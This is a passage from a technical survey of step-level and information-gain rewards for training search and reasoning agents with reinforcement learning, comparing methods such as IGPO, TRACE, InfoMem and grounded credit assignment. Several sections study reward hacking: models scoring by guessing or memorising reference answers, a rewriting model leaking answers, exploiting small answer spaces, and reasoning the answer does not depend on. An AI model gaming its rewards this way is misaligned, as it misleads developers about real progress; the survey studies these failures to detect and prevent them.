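Chen and colleagues find three faults in IGPO's procedure, and A²TGPO addresses each. The first is that IGPO compares searches made in different situations. A rollout's opening search starts from almost no evidence and tends to bring the largest gain, so it scores highly against a common mean just for coming first. A²TGPO compares a gain only with the gains of other rollouts at the same turn on the same question, which it calls a turn group. Contexts within a turn group had an average similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.38 for contexts at different turns. But the similarity within groups fell from 0.86 at the first turn to 0.42 at the fifth, so the comparison is less fair late in a rollout.

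In the two-rollout example, the first searches now get +1 and −1. Only one rollout reaches a second and third search, so the code sets the gains for those searches to zero. The confirming search is no longer penalized, but the search that found the river is not rewarded either. This happens less often in larger groups, but it still happens because few rollouts reach the latest turns.

Another fault is that the sum over later turns has more terms for an early turn than for a late one, so an early turn's advantage tends to be larger, whether positive or negative. A²TGPO therefore divides the sum by √*n* before adding the standardized outcome reward, since the variance of a sum of *n* independent terms grows in proportion to *n*. But the terms are probably not independent, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a very productive search leaves less for later searches to gain. If the terms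 offset each other in this way, the division would shrink the advantages of early turns too much.

The last fix changes the clipping rule, which limits how far one update can move the policy. IGPO uses the same limit for every turn, while A²TGPO widens it for turns with above-average gains and narrows it for the others. For example, with a maximum adjustment of 50%, a turn whose gain is one standard deviation above its group's average would get a 23% wider limit.

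Chen and colleagues added the repairs one at a time with Qwen3-4B, on questions that chain several facts:

| Method | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 46.0 |
| IGPO | 44.9 |
| IGPO with turn groups | 46.3 |
| Turn groups and division by √*n* | 46.7 |
| Turn groups, division and adaptive clipping | 48.1 |

Turn groups and adaptive clipping each added about 1.4 points. The division added 0.4, less than the variation between seeds in IG-Search's experiments on similar questions. It is hard to tell how much of the clipping gain comes from making it adaptive, because A²TGPO also limits the change in a whole turn's probability instead of each token's, and the ablation does not report the effect of this separately. In AT2PO, a tree method from an overlapping group of researchers, the same switch from token to turn limits added 2.4 points without any likelihood reward.

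The table is also an outside test of IGPO, though by developers of a competing method. IGPO scored below GRPO here and only 0.2 to 0.3 points above it with two other models. One of these was Qwen2.5-7B, for which Wang and colleagues had reported a 6.8-point lead in word overlap. The two evaluations used different search engines and measures, but the step reward does not bring a large improvement in every setting.

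### Adding turn credit without standardizing it

TRACE avoids the price per search by leaving turn credit as it is. Tao and colleagues standardize only the outcome reward and give each token in a tool call the advantage

$$\hat A=A^{\text{out}}+0.2\,r^{\text{turn}}$$

A search that changes nothing and leads to nothing gets no turn credit, however well the group's other searches did. Outcome-only training penalizes useful searches in a failed rollout as heavily as the final mistake. Tao and colleagues want to fix this, but turn credit only partly offsets the penalty. In a group where three of eight rollouts succeed, a failed one has an outcome advantage of −0.77. A useful search with turn credit of 1.05 then has a combined advantage of −0.56, so training still discourages it, though less than the searches around it. It would need turn credit of about 3.9 for the combined advantage to be positive.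 When the whole group fails, the outcome advantage is zero, so turn credit alone determines whether training encourages or discourages a search.

TRACE also adds a share of the outcome advantage to the turn credit of calls whose look-ahead reaches the end of the rollout. This raises the outcome advantage's total weight from 1 to 1.32 for the last call and 1.20 for the third from last, so these calls receive more blame for a failure than earlier ones.

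TRACE's ablations support the mixture, since a moderate weight on turn credit worked best. Tao and colleagues suggest that with too much weight, the frozen model's readiness to answer overrides actual correctness. The ablations do not compare standardized with unstandardized turn credit, so they do not show how much that choice matters.

### Likelihood rewards for successful rollouts only

InfoMem gives a rollout zero reward if its answer is wrong, whatever its final memory contains, and $1+0.2\,\tilde r$ if its answer is correct. Here $\tilde r$ is the rollout's likelihood gain, standardized among the successful rollouts. Han and colleagues reason that a failed rollout may combine a good memory with a poor answer, or the reverse, which makes its gain hard to interpret.

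The rule guarantees that success outranks failure when several rollouts succeed. Among eight values, none can lie more than 2.65 standard deviations below the mean, so the worst successful rollout still earns at least 0.47. GRPO then standardizes the rewards again, with effects that depend on the number of successes:

| Correct rollouts out of eight | What the likelihood gain contributes |
|---|---|
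| None | Nothing: all rewards are zero |
| One | Almost always nothing: any positive reward gives that rollout +2.65 |
| Two to seven | A ranking of the successful rollouts |
| Eight | The entire update, at full strength |

In the last row, the outcome rewards are equal, so the weight of 0.2 cancels when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. InfoMem thus restores a learning signal in groups where every answer is correct, from which the model can learn to write better memories, but not in groups where every answer is wrong.

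Han and colleagues tested the success-only gate by instead giving the likelihood reward to failed rollouts only, or to all rollouts. In both cases, validation accuracy rose at first and then collapsed midway through training. When all rollouts received the reward, accuracy stayed near zero after the collapse. They also ran all three versions without the outcome reward, and only the success-only version kept improving. That version still needs a correctness check to decide which rollouts receive the likelihood reward.

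Standardizing among the successes also helped. Without it, accuracy fell on all four benchmarks. On CorpusQA, it fell from 19.5% to 16.1%, just below the 16.4% achieved with outcome rewards alone.

The gate gives no reward to good steps in failed rollouts. In the river rollout that ended in "Neckar", the searches for Calw and the Nagold would go unrewarded, although crediting such searches is a main purpose of IGPO and TRACE. The collapse in Han and colleagues' experiment may not happen with IGPO and TRACE. InfoMem gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so rewarding a failed rollout for its memory also reinforces its wrong answer. In IGPO, the answer turn gets only the outcome reward, so rewarding the searches does not reinforce the answer.

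Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents*, checked how well a search's gain predicts the outcome. A positive gain on the first search preceded a correct answer 87.5% of the time, but a positive gain on a later search did so only 54.3% of the time, so late gains are weak evidence of success. A late search may still have been useful if the mistake came afterwards, but a gate at the end of the rollout cannot distinguish such a search from a worthless one.

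### Restoring differences to uniform groups

Dou gives another reason for mixing the rewards. When every rollout in a group has the same outcome, step rewards can still differ, which gives GRPO nonzero advantages. Dou calls this variance injection and presents a training run in which GRPO failed without it. Qwen2.5-3B was trained to read documents and answer HotpotQA questions, with a penalty of −2 for output in an invalid format. Word overlap with the reference answer reached 0.430 after 50 updates, then fell to zero. By update 150 every output was invalid, so all rewards were −2, all advantages were zero, and the reward could no longer correct the model.

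CIGPO standardizes gains and outcome rewards separately because the gains ranged from −17 to +29, while word overlap cannot exceed 1. It does not add up later rewards. The weight of the gains rises from 0.1 to 0.3 during training so the model can learn the format first. In Dou's experiment, word overlap rose to 0.518 and invalid outputs fell to 12.3%. However, exact match peaked at 24.2% halfway through training and ended at 15.0%.

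Uniform groups explain why the GRPO run could not recover, but not why its outputs became invalid in the first place. At update 50, 21% of outputs were invalid. Dou used groups of only two rollouts, so if the errors were spread evenly, about a third of the groups contained one valid and one invalid output. Those groups rewarded the valid format, yet the share of invalid outputs rose to 90% over the next 50 updates, so something else must have driven the increase. Step rewards could not have helped the collapsed model recover either, because it no longer read any documents and so had no reading steps to reward.

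Variation in rewards is also not useful in itself, since random rewards would vary too. Dou shows that the gains carry some information, as they total 4.06 on average in correct rollouts and 2.10 in wrong ones, but does not compare them with random or shuffled rewards. The experiment also favours the argument by using two rollouts per group, the size at which GRPO most often provides no learning signal.

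Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, make the weight of the step reward depend on how uniform the group is. Their agents talk to users whose requests leave out details, and the step reward measures how much a reply changes the probability of the agent's next action, so it needs no reference answer. With $\sigma_{\text{out}}$ as the standard deviation of the group's outcome rewards, the combined advantage is

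$$\hat A=A^{\text{out}}+\frac{\beta}{1+e^{\,\sigma_{\text{out}}/\tau}}\,A^{\text{info}}$$

InfoPO's weight on the step reward is β/2 when all outcomes in a group are equal and shrinks as they spread, faster for smaller τ. In a group split evenly between right and wrong answers, the weight is about 0.007β with τ = 0.1 and 0.38β with τ = 1. When every answer in a group is wrong, InfoPO therefore gives the step reward its greatest weight, while InfoMem gives it none.

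Kong and colleagues prove that an agent must gain a minimum amount of information from its user to succeed reliably. Gaining that information does not guarantee success, because a reply can change the agent's next action without bringing it closer to what the user wants. Their method therefore still needs the outcome reward when the outcomes differ. They report that the complete method improves on GRPO-based methods by 14% to 16%.

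### Correcting a teacher's scores

In on-policy distillation, a larger teacher model replaces the outcome reward. The student writes the rollout, and training makes each token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if the teacher gives it a lower one. The teacher scores a search query without access to its results, so it can penalize a query that retrieves the decisive page. In 300 rollouts by a 2-billion-parameter student, Li and colleagues found that the teacher's score and the query's information gain had opposite signs for 43.7% of searches. The first search accounted for 51.1% of the total absolute information gain but only 18.0% of the tokens, and standard distillation weights all tokens equally.

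Their method, IG-OPD, uses information gain to correct both problems. It first gives turns nearly equal weight regardless of length, with up to 10% more for those with a large positive or negative gain. It then adds $\alpha g_t$, spread over the query's tokens, where $g_t$ is the search's gain in log-probability under the teacher. $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 10 over 60 updates.

Table by table, the student's accuracy on MMSearch, a set of questions with images, rose as follows:

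| Training method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard distillation | 55.7 |
| Equal weight for every turn | 58.3 |
| More weight for turns with large gains or losses | 60.0 |
| Correction of query scores as well | 62.0 |

Equal weights, which don't use information gain, accounted for 2.6 of the 6.3 points. Across six benchmarks, IG-OPD outperformed standard distillation by 3.4 points for the 2-billion-parameter student and 1.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter student. IGPO, trained from the same starting models, scored within half a point of standard distillation at both sizes and about one point higher than GRPO.

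The gains telescope here too, so in an idealized version the student learns to imitate the teacher's distribution over rollouts, with each rollout's probability multiplied by roughly $P^{\alpha}$, where *P* is the final answer likelihood. At α = 10, doubling the likelihood multiplies a rollout's weight by about a thousand. Zhang and colleagues derive a similar target for IGRPO, but they reach it by choosing which prefixes to continue instead of changing the reward. IG-OPD's updates differ from this ideal, partly because they reweight the turns. At full strength the correction is about half the size of the teacher's signal, and raising α to 15 lowered accuracy to 59.7%.

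IG-OPD does not subtract a group mean from the gains, so a full-strength correction penalized searching in general early in training, when the student's searches mostly lowered the answer likelihood. Average rollout length fell from 6.06 to 5.29 turns within 40 updates at full strength, but was still 5.78 with the gradual increase in α.

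## Reproducing the reference answer and other ways to score without progress

A model can earn a likelihood reward by repeating the reference answer, even though it never sees that answer during a rollout. The training code computes every reward from the answer, so over many updates the rewards pass information about it into the model's parameters. The model can also guess the answer, or copy it from a retrieved page that mentions it without supporting it. In all these forms of answer reproduction, the likelihood rises without the reasoning or evidence that should have raised it.

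### How an unseen answer reaches the model

The most direct way to score without progress is through the supervised term of the gradient, which trains the model to write *a\** after whatever trace it sampled. IGPO and RLPR prevent this by blocking the gradient through the reward, while VeriFree only limits it.

When the reference is long, the supervised term mostly trains the model to reproduce its wording. Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw this on both proofs and Alpaca's general instructions. Under the log-probability reward, Llama's average trace shrank from 134 tokens to 14, and its perplexity on the reference responses fell from 3.85 to 2.56, the same as with supervised fine-tuning without reasoning.

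Even with the gradient blocked, the model can learn to recall reference answers. Suppose training passes over the river question several times. In the first pass, one rollout in eight guesses "Nagold" before searching and scores well, so the update makes that guess more likely. By the third pass, half the rollouts may open with it. The model has then learned the answer to one training question, which doesn't help it answer a question about another town.

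Retrieved text can also raise the score without progress. In the slower river rollout, a page listing several rivers of the region raised the answer likelihood from 0.06 to 0.40, although the list did not indicate which river runs through Calw. Some rewards check only whether the retrieved text contains the reference answer as a substring, including a search reward in *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A likelihood is less crude because the scoring model also reads the surrounding text, but it can still rise when the text only mentions the answer. The shortcut margin that Qian and colleagues use would not catch such a page either, since it tests whether less evidence would be enough. Only rewards for evidence coverage directly check whether the right documents were retrieved.

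No controlled experiment appears to have measured how much of a step-level likelihood reward comes from answer reproduction. One simple test would be to track the average gain per search on training questions and on new ones. If the gain rises only on the training questions, recall is the likely cause. Without such a test, the case that answer reproduction contributes to the reward depends on theory and on experiments in related settings.

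### What a guess is worth on average

There is a theoretical reason to expect guessing to be unprofitable. Let $P(h)$ be the full probability that the model gives to the reference answer after prefix *h*, and let *y* be the text it writes next. Call the model a coherent predictor if its probability before writing equals the average of its probabilities afterwards:

$$P(h)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h)}\big[P(h,y)\big]$$

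The expected change in probability from the model's own text is then zero. By Jensen's inequality, the expected change in log-probability is zero or negative. Retrieved text can still produce a gain on average, because it comes from outside the model and can depend on the true answer.

In this invented example, the model gives "Nagold" a probability of 0.20 and then writes down a guess at the river, choosing each name as often as it believes in it:

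| Guess | Chance of writing it | Likelihood afterwards | Change in probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagold | 0.20 | 0.900 | +0.700 | +1.50 |
| Another river | 0.80 | 0.025 | −0.175 | −2.08 |
| Average | | 0.200 | 0 | −1.36 |

Habitual guessing gains nothing under a probability reward and loses under a log-probability reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues report a similar loss in trained models. For Llama on MATH, they computed the average log-probability per token of the reference answer after single traces, and again after first averaging the answer's probability over 32 traces. The difference is roughly what a coherent predictor loses by committing to one trace. It was 0.65 after training with the probability reward but only 0.11 after training with the log-probability reward. This fits the arithmetic, since only the logarithm heavily penalizes a confident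 wrong commitment.

A reward that averages zero can still change the model, because the update depends on how the reward differs between guesses. Suppose one parameter, a logit, controls how often the model writes "Nagold" here. The expected push on that parameter is

$$0.20\times0.80\times(r_{\text{right}}-r_{\text{wrong}})$$

which is 0.14 for changes in probability and 0.57 for changes in log-probability. Both are positive, so training reinforces the guess that happened to be right. An outcome reward does the same when a guess leads to a correct final answer. The step reward also moves credit away from the searches. If a lucky guess raises the likelihood to 0.90 at the start, the searches that later find the evidence can share a gain of at most 0.10.

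The average is zero only because falls in likelihood count as well as rises. MIG's watermark reward does not count falls, so a guess in the example would average a reward of 0.20 × 1.50 = 0.30.

### Where real models depart from the argument

The argument assumes that the same model writes and scores the guess, but some methods, such as TRACE, use a frozen scoring model. Suppose training has raised the policy's chance of writing "Nagold" to 0.60, while the frozen copy still scores each guess as in the table. A guess now gains 0.35 in probability and 0.07 in log-probability on average, so the policy is rewarded for memorizing the answer. If the current policy did the scoring, its likelihood before the guess would also have risen, removing most of this gain.

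A language model can also treat its own guess as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A sequence model learns from records of an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened the right box. When the model has to choose without that knowledge, it picks a box at random. The chance of a prize is then 50%, but the model predicts one with certainty because the chosen box always held the prize in its training data.

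This delusion is consistent with the equation for a coherent predictor. Before choosing, the model gives box 1 a probability of 0.5. Afterwards the probability is 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so the average is still 0.5. A coherent model's probabilities can therefore change as much after an uninformed guess as after real evidence. Text on the web is like the expert's record, since people who write that a river is the Nagold usually know that it is. Training reinforces a lucky guess more strongly when the change in probability is larger.

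Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's own actions as interventions, so that a choice made without knowledge leaves the probabilities of the two boxes unchanged. A guess would then earn no reward, whether right or wrong. They show that supervised training can teach a model to treat its actions this way if the error signals are counterfactual. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) argues that later training on the correct distribution, collected online, can remove the delusion with few resources. No one has reported testing either remedy with likelihood rewards for search or reasoning steps.

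Real models also violate the equation itself. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had a separate judge model rate how strongly a model believed a claim at the start and end of its reasoning, then regressed the change in belief on the initial belief. For a coherent predictor the slope is zero, because the initial belief should not predict the direction of the update. They found mostly positive slopes in event forecasting, disputed value questions and reviews of academic papers, meaning that models tended to reason themselves further towards what they already believed. Where the true outcome was known, steeper slopes were associated with less accurate forecasts.

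With a slope of this kind, reasoning without new evidence would receive a positive likelihood reward on average when the model already favoured the reference answer, and a negative one when it leaned the other way. For example, if the expected change is 0.1 times the initial belief's distance from 0.5, a model that starts at 0.80 gains 0.03 on average by continuing to write.

The direction of the bias varies between tasks. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) used a similar regression on models that optimize biochemical designs from incoming data and ruled out entrenchment, finding instead that the first update overwrote most of the prior belief. Both studies infer beliefs from written reasoning, which may differ from the token probabilities that a reward uses. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) works with predictive distributions directly and cites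 earlier synthetic experiments by Falck and colleagues in which language models also failed the test. It is therefore unsafe to assume coherence, but none of these experiments measures the resulting bias in a training reward.

### Reasoning written towards a visible answer

When a model cannot solve a problem, developers may give it the solution, ask for reasoning that leads to it, and train on the result. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of this practice. Qwen3-8B wrote reasoning for 935 mathematics problems, both with the answer hidden and with it shown. The researchers kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set.

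The copy trained on answer-blind reasoning scored 95.1% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, about the same as before training, while the copy trained on answer-conditioned reasoning scored 78.9%. On AIME competition problems, they scored 71.7% and 44.4%, respectively. Each score is an average over three seeds. Shortening the answer-blind reasoning to match the length of the answer-conditioned reasoning hardly changed the result, so length does not explain the gap.

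Most of the damage came from the request to work towards the answer:

| Prompt for writing the training reasoning | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer hidden | 95.1 |
| Answer shown, with a request to arrive at it | 78.9 |
| Answer shown, with an instruction to derive it first | 90.7 |
| Answer shown, with either of two neutral instructions | 93.7 and 94.3 |

Answer-conditioned reasoning also stated the answer early more often, within the first fifth of the text in 47.4% of examples, compared with 26.6% of answer-blind ones. When Lee and colleagues trained only on the examples that stated the answer early, accuracy fell to 64.2%. They then deleted the line in each example that first gave the answer, typically about 1.4% of the text, and accuracy after training recovered to 88.8%. On new problems, where the trained model could not see the answer, it also stated its own answer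 early more often and sometimes wrote at length without finishing.

At first sight this is bad news for likelihood rewards, which push a model towards the same kind of reasoning. Multiplying each trace's probability by the likelihood of the answer after it gives, by Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{\pi(z\mid q)\,p_z}{\sum_{z'}\pi(z'\mid q)\,p_{z'}}=\pi(z\mid q,a^*)$$

which is the model's distribution over traces given that the answer is *a\**. But keeping only the correct answer-blind traces makes the same selection, provided the checker accepts a single string, and the model trained on those traces lost nothing. The harm came from what a model writes when someone asks it to justify a known answer. The experiment therefore does not show that likelihood rewards degrade reasoning. It does suggest monitoring how early traces state the answer, because a reward that reinforces lucky guesses could produce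 the same habit.

The penalty also varied across eight models, from 1.2 to 29.8 points. It was larger where showing the answer caused a greater rise in early statements, with a correlation of 0.96. There was no penalty on multiple-choice tests that require little derivation. Showing the answer only for problems that the model had failed to solve still led to a penalty of 4.0 points.

Showing a model only the final answer may have little effect. Xiang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching the Way, Not the Answer*, gave a frozen vision-language model different extra information and measured how its token probabilities changed. The final answer alone barely changed them, while a complete worked solution changed them most and sharply shortened the model's responses, which suggests that the model was relying on the solution instead of reasoning.

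Their defence replaces the solution with a hint about where to look in the image and how to proceed, with anything that reveals the answer removed. The model given this hint then guides the student on rollouts the student failed. With a 2-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy to 61.2%, compared with 50.6% for GRPO and 44.1% for self-distillation with privileged solutions. However, much larger models that had seen the answer wrote the hints, so some of the gain may come from those models' knowledge of how to solve the problems, as well as from hiding the answer.

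### Penalizing the same gain

A model that isn't given the answer can still leak it by solving the problem. In *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train a 4-billion-parameter refiner model to rewrite questions so that other models can solve them more easily. The refiner is given only the question, and its reward depends on whether a separate solver then answers correctly. It can therefore score well by working out the answer and putting it in the rewritten question *q′*.

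To discourage this, they subtract a fixed penalty when the rewriting makes the reference answer much more predictable to a judge model. The test compares the answer's perplexity before and after the rewriting, and leaving aside a small constant it is equivalent to

$$\ell(a^*\mid q')-\ell(a^*\mid q)>\log\tau$$

where τ is the tolerated ratio of the perplexities. The left side is the information gain in average log-probability, the quantity that IGPO pays a search agent to increase. Here a large gain costs the refiner reward, because its job is to clarify the question and leave the solving to another model. The number itself cannot distinguish a helpful step from a leaked answer, and the interpretation depends on what the step was supposed to do.

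Without the penalty, validation accuracy rose quickly and then declined late in training, as one would expect if the refiner had begun to supply answers. Final accuracy was 0.6 to 2.2 points lower without the penalty than with it in all six reported comparisons (three solvers on two mathematics tests). This is the nearest available evidence that models learn to earn rewards by stating answers they have not seen. However, the reward was for the solver's correctness, and the likelihood was used only as a detector.

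The threshold also can't cleanly separate leaks from legitimate simplifications. One legitimate rewriting turned a question about vertical asymptotes into one about the values of *x* that make a denominator zero, which made the answer easier to predict without giving it away. A threshold strict enough to catch partial leaks would also penalize simplifications like this one.

### Right answers from wrong steps

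When rewards come from sampled continuations, a step gains nothing by imitating the wording of the reference answer, but it can still earn reward if the model guesses correctly. A continuation counts as a success whether the model derived the answer from the step or reached it some other way, so Math-Shepherd's hard labels can mark faulty steps as good.

The problem is worst when few answers are possible. If a faulty step leaves the model choosing at random among four options, eight continuations will include at least one success 90% of the time. For a true-or-false question, the figure is 99.6%. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) calls this a finite-answer-space loophole, and finds that accuracy on training questions diverges from test accuracy as models learn to exploit such loopholes.

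Using soft labels and rewarding changes in step value reduces the damage from lucky guesses. With four answer options, random guessing gives every step a value of at least 0.25. A faulty step that lowers the value from 0.80 to 0.25 gets a reward of −0.55, and a pointless step that starts and ends at 0.25 gets zero on average. The final-answer reward still gives full credit for each lucky guess.

Open-ended questions have a subtler version of the same fault. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes models that solve science problems by guessing an answer and checking that it fits, when the problem calls for a derivation. It conjectures that training on final answers favours this approach, because guessing and checking always beats giving up and the reward is the same whether the answer was derived or found by trial. It proposes penalizing the process during training, but no controlled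 training experiment has yet tested either the conjecture or the remedy.

If guessing and verifying works equally well from any prefix, it also makes step values less informative, for the same reason that an overly capable prover does in Setlur and colleagues' example.

### Correct answers without retrieved support

A search agent can give the right answer from memory after its searches have found nothing. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, separate this case from real success by checking whether any retrieved text contains the reference answer:

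| | Final answer correct | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text contains the answer | Grounded success | Evidence misused, or search budget exhausted |
| Retrieved text does not contain it | Unsupported correctness | Failed search and wrong answer |

They applied this check to Search-R1, a method that trains search agents with outcome rewards, using Qwen2.5-3B. Training improved exact match on all seven question sets. However, the share of correct answers with retrieved support fell from 84.0% to 42.9% on Bamboogle and from 88.3% to 71.8% on MuSiQue. The agent also retrieved the answer less often on both sets. The average share across all seven sets still rose slightly, from 75.0% to 76.9%.

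Liu and colleagues explain the decline with an identity for GRPO's advantages. Let $p_H$ be the fraction of a group's *n* rollouts that retrieved the answer, σ the standard deviation of the rewards, and Δ the accuracy of those rollouts minus the accuracy of the others. The advantages of the rollouts that retrieved the answer then add up to

$$\frac{n\,p_H(1-p_H)}{\sigma}\,\Delta$$

In a group of eight where four rollouts found the evidence and three of those answered correctly, the total depends on how well the other four did from memory:

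| Correct answers among the four without evidence | Δ | Total advantage of the four with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.50 | +2.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −1.51 |

As the model memorizes more answers, the reward for finding evidence shrinks and can turn into a penalty. A step value behaves similarly, because finding the right page hardly changes the success rate if most continuations succeed from memory. The estimate is still accurate, but it measures only the chance of a correct answer, and the developer may also want the answer to be based on a source.

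The proposed correction, Grounded Credit Assignment (GCA), adjusts each token's advantage by up to 10% according to what that part of the rollout achieved. In a failed rollout with an advantage of −1, the advantage can rise to −0.95 for searches up to the first page containing the answer and fall to −1.10 for the wrong answer. In a successful rollout with an advantage of +1, a correct answer from memory loses at most 0.01 if the collection contained the evidence. When the collection lacks the answer, the code excludes rollouts with correct answers from the update.

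GCA raised average exact match over three seeds from 37.4% to 43.1% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 46.3% to 52.6% for a 30-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's share of supported answers rose to 93.4%. It retrieved the answer on 64.7% of questions, compared with 45.8% under Search-R1, but was hardly more accurate when it did, so the improvement came from finding evidence more often. Since the deduction for unsupported answers is so small, most of the improvement is probably due to the milder treatment of useful searches in failed rollouts. A version without the 10% limit became unstable and collapsed.

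The rise in supported answers is weaker evidence than the rise in accuracy, because GCA trains on the same string match that the evaluation uses. A page that lists the Nagold among other rivers counts as support under this test.

### Reasoning that the answer does not depend on

Reasoning without retrieval has a counterpart to the unsupported answer. A model may settle on its answer immediately and then write a derivation that has no influence on it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure this by cutting a trace short after each token and forcing the model to answer. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's own final answer after the first *k* of *T* tokens. Their score for causal importance is the average distance between these probabilities and the last one:

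$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. If the answer is as likely after the first token as after the last, the score is zero and the reasoning made no difference. A second score, for sufficiency, tests whether another model can find the answer from the reasoning. The code deletes the answer from the trace and then checks whether the other model gives the same answer with and without the question.

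When Qwen2.5-3B was trained with outcome rewards on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks, the causal importance of its reasoning fell on 19 tasks and the sufficiency fell on 17. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer directly, without reasoning, did about as well or better. Since the model didn't need the reasoning on those tasks, the outcome reward gave it no incentive to preserve it.

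Reading such a trace may not reveal the problem. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) calls it implicit reward hacking when plausible reasoning conceals a shortcut, and proposes measuring how much reasoning effort the model needed. An unusually early answer is suspicious by that standard, but a reward for information gain would treat the same early rise in likelihood as progress if the answer matched the reference.

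Yu and colleagues tested two defences. Fine-tuning on a small set of good reasoning traces before reinforcement learning raised both scores, and they kept improving during reinforcement learning. Adding rewards for causal importance and sufficiency to the outcome reward also raised both scores. This second method needed no expert traces, and its accuracy was about the same as with outcome rewards alone.

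The added reward may also be exploitable. A model can score higher on causal importance by making its answer depend more on the reasoning, or just by making the answer less likely when the reasoning is cut short. Blocking gradients through the reward, as IGPO does, would not fully remove this incentive, because the model can also learn to write traces that delay the answer. Final accuracy would not reveal the delay, since the model still answers correctly once the trace is complete.

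## Rewards based on evidence, judges and contrasting answers

A reward for an intermediate step can use signals other than the probability of one reference answer. It can depend on which evidence the agent has retrieved, how the right answer compares with plausible wrong ones, whether a reply changed what the agent did next, or how another model judges the step. It can also count different wordings as the same answer. Each alternative removes a way to earn reward without making progress, but most need data that ordinary question-and-answer datasets don't contain.

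### Looking for the answer in the retrieved text

The simplest evidence reward searches the retrieved text for the reference answer. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, paid it only to rollouts that ended in a wrong answer. A correct answer in the right format earns 1, while a wrong answer in the right format earns

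$$r=\lambda_f+\lambda_r\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the retrieved text contains }a^*\}$$

where $\lambda_f$ rewards the format and $\lambda_r$, set to 0.1, rewards having found the answer. The method needs no data beyond the reference answer, but it brought little benefit. These are the averages over seven question sets:

| Exact match (%) | Without retrieval reward | With retrieval reward |
|---|---|---|
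| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 38.9 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 42.0 | 41.0 |

Increasing $\lambda_r$ made the results worse. Jin and colleagues conclude that the outcome reward already teaches the model to write good queries.

Giving the reward to the whole rollout may also have contributed. Under GRPO, the search that found the answer then gets no more credit than the searches that found nothing, and a rollout that ends in a wrong answer is penalized less. Later experiments with the same kind of text match suggest that this matters.

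### Covering the annotated evidence

In their controlled comparison of retrieval rewards, Huang and colleagues tested answer matching against evidence coverage. Each training question comes with a set *V* of subquestions and the passages that answer them. Coverage after search *t* is

$$\phi_t=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}c_v(t)$$

where $c_v(t)$ is 1 if the agent has retrieved every passage required for subquestion *v*, and 0 otherwise. A search earns the rise in coverage. Passages count from the moment the agent retrieves them, so coverage never falls and the agent cannot collect a reward by losing evidence and finding it again.

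A stricter version credits a subquestion only once the agent has the evidence for the subquestions it depends on. Suppose an agent working on the river question guesses that Hesse came from Calw, retrieves the passage on the town's river, and then retrieves the one on his birthplace. Plain coverage gives a reward of 0.5 for each search, while the stricter version gives 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

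Unlike answer matching, coverage gives no reward for a page that merely lists the Nagold among several rivers, unless it is one of the annotated passages. But coverage can also fail to reward a page elsewhere in the collection that states the right fact, because that page may not match the annotation.

The main drawback is the work needed to produce the annotations. Huang and colleagues avoided hand labelling by building their questions from linked Wikidata facts and keeping the Wikipedia passage supporting each fact. This works for synthetic questions, but existing question sets often lack records of the supporting facts and passages.

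During Qwen3-4B's training, the bonus for the whole rollout was a quarter of the final coverage or answer-match score. To credit individual searches, the code compared each search with searches at the same step in other rollouts and added the result to the advantage of the query tokens. Outcome rewards alone gave an average word overlap of 51.25%.

| Average word overlap (%) | Bonus for the whole rollout | Credit for the query | Credit shuffled between rollouts |
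|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 | 52.22 |
| Coverage with prerequisites | 52.82 | 52.96 | – |
| Answer match | below 52.82 | 53.51 | 50.39 |

Answer matching raised scores by more than two points when each query received the credit it had earned. In the shuffled runs, searches received credit that other rollouts had earned at the same step, and answer matching did worse than outcome rewards alone. Shuffling also removed about two thirds of the gain from coverage. The training data and algorithms differ from those of Jin and colleagues, so these results do not fully explain theirs, but they show that a text match can be useful.

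Coverage's lead over answer matching is 0.8 points, about as large as the variation between seeds that IG-Search reported. The lead is larger on questions that chain several facts, where the final answer string contains little information about the earlier facts. Requiring prerequisites made almost no difference to the result with the whole-rollout bonus but lowered it by 1.4 points with query credit.

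The experiment also tests the common argument that step rewards help by providing a learning signal when every outcome in a group is the same. Restricting coverage credit to such groups reduced word overlap by 2.27 points, while removing it only from those groups reduced overlap by only 0.32 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from groups where the outcome reward already provided a signal. Uniform groups could matter more with a right-or-wrong outcome reward, which produces more ties than the word-overlap reward used here.

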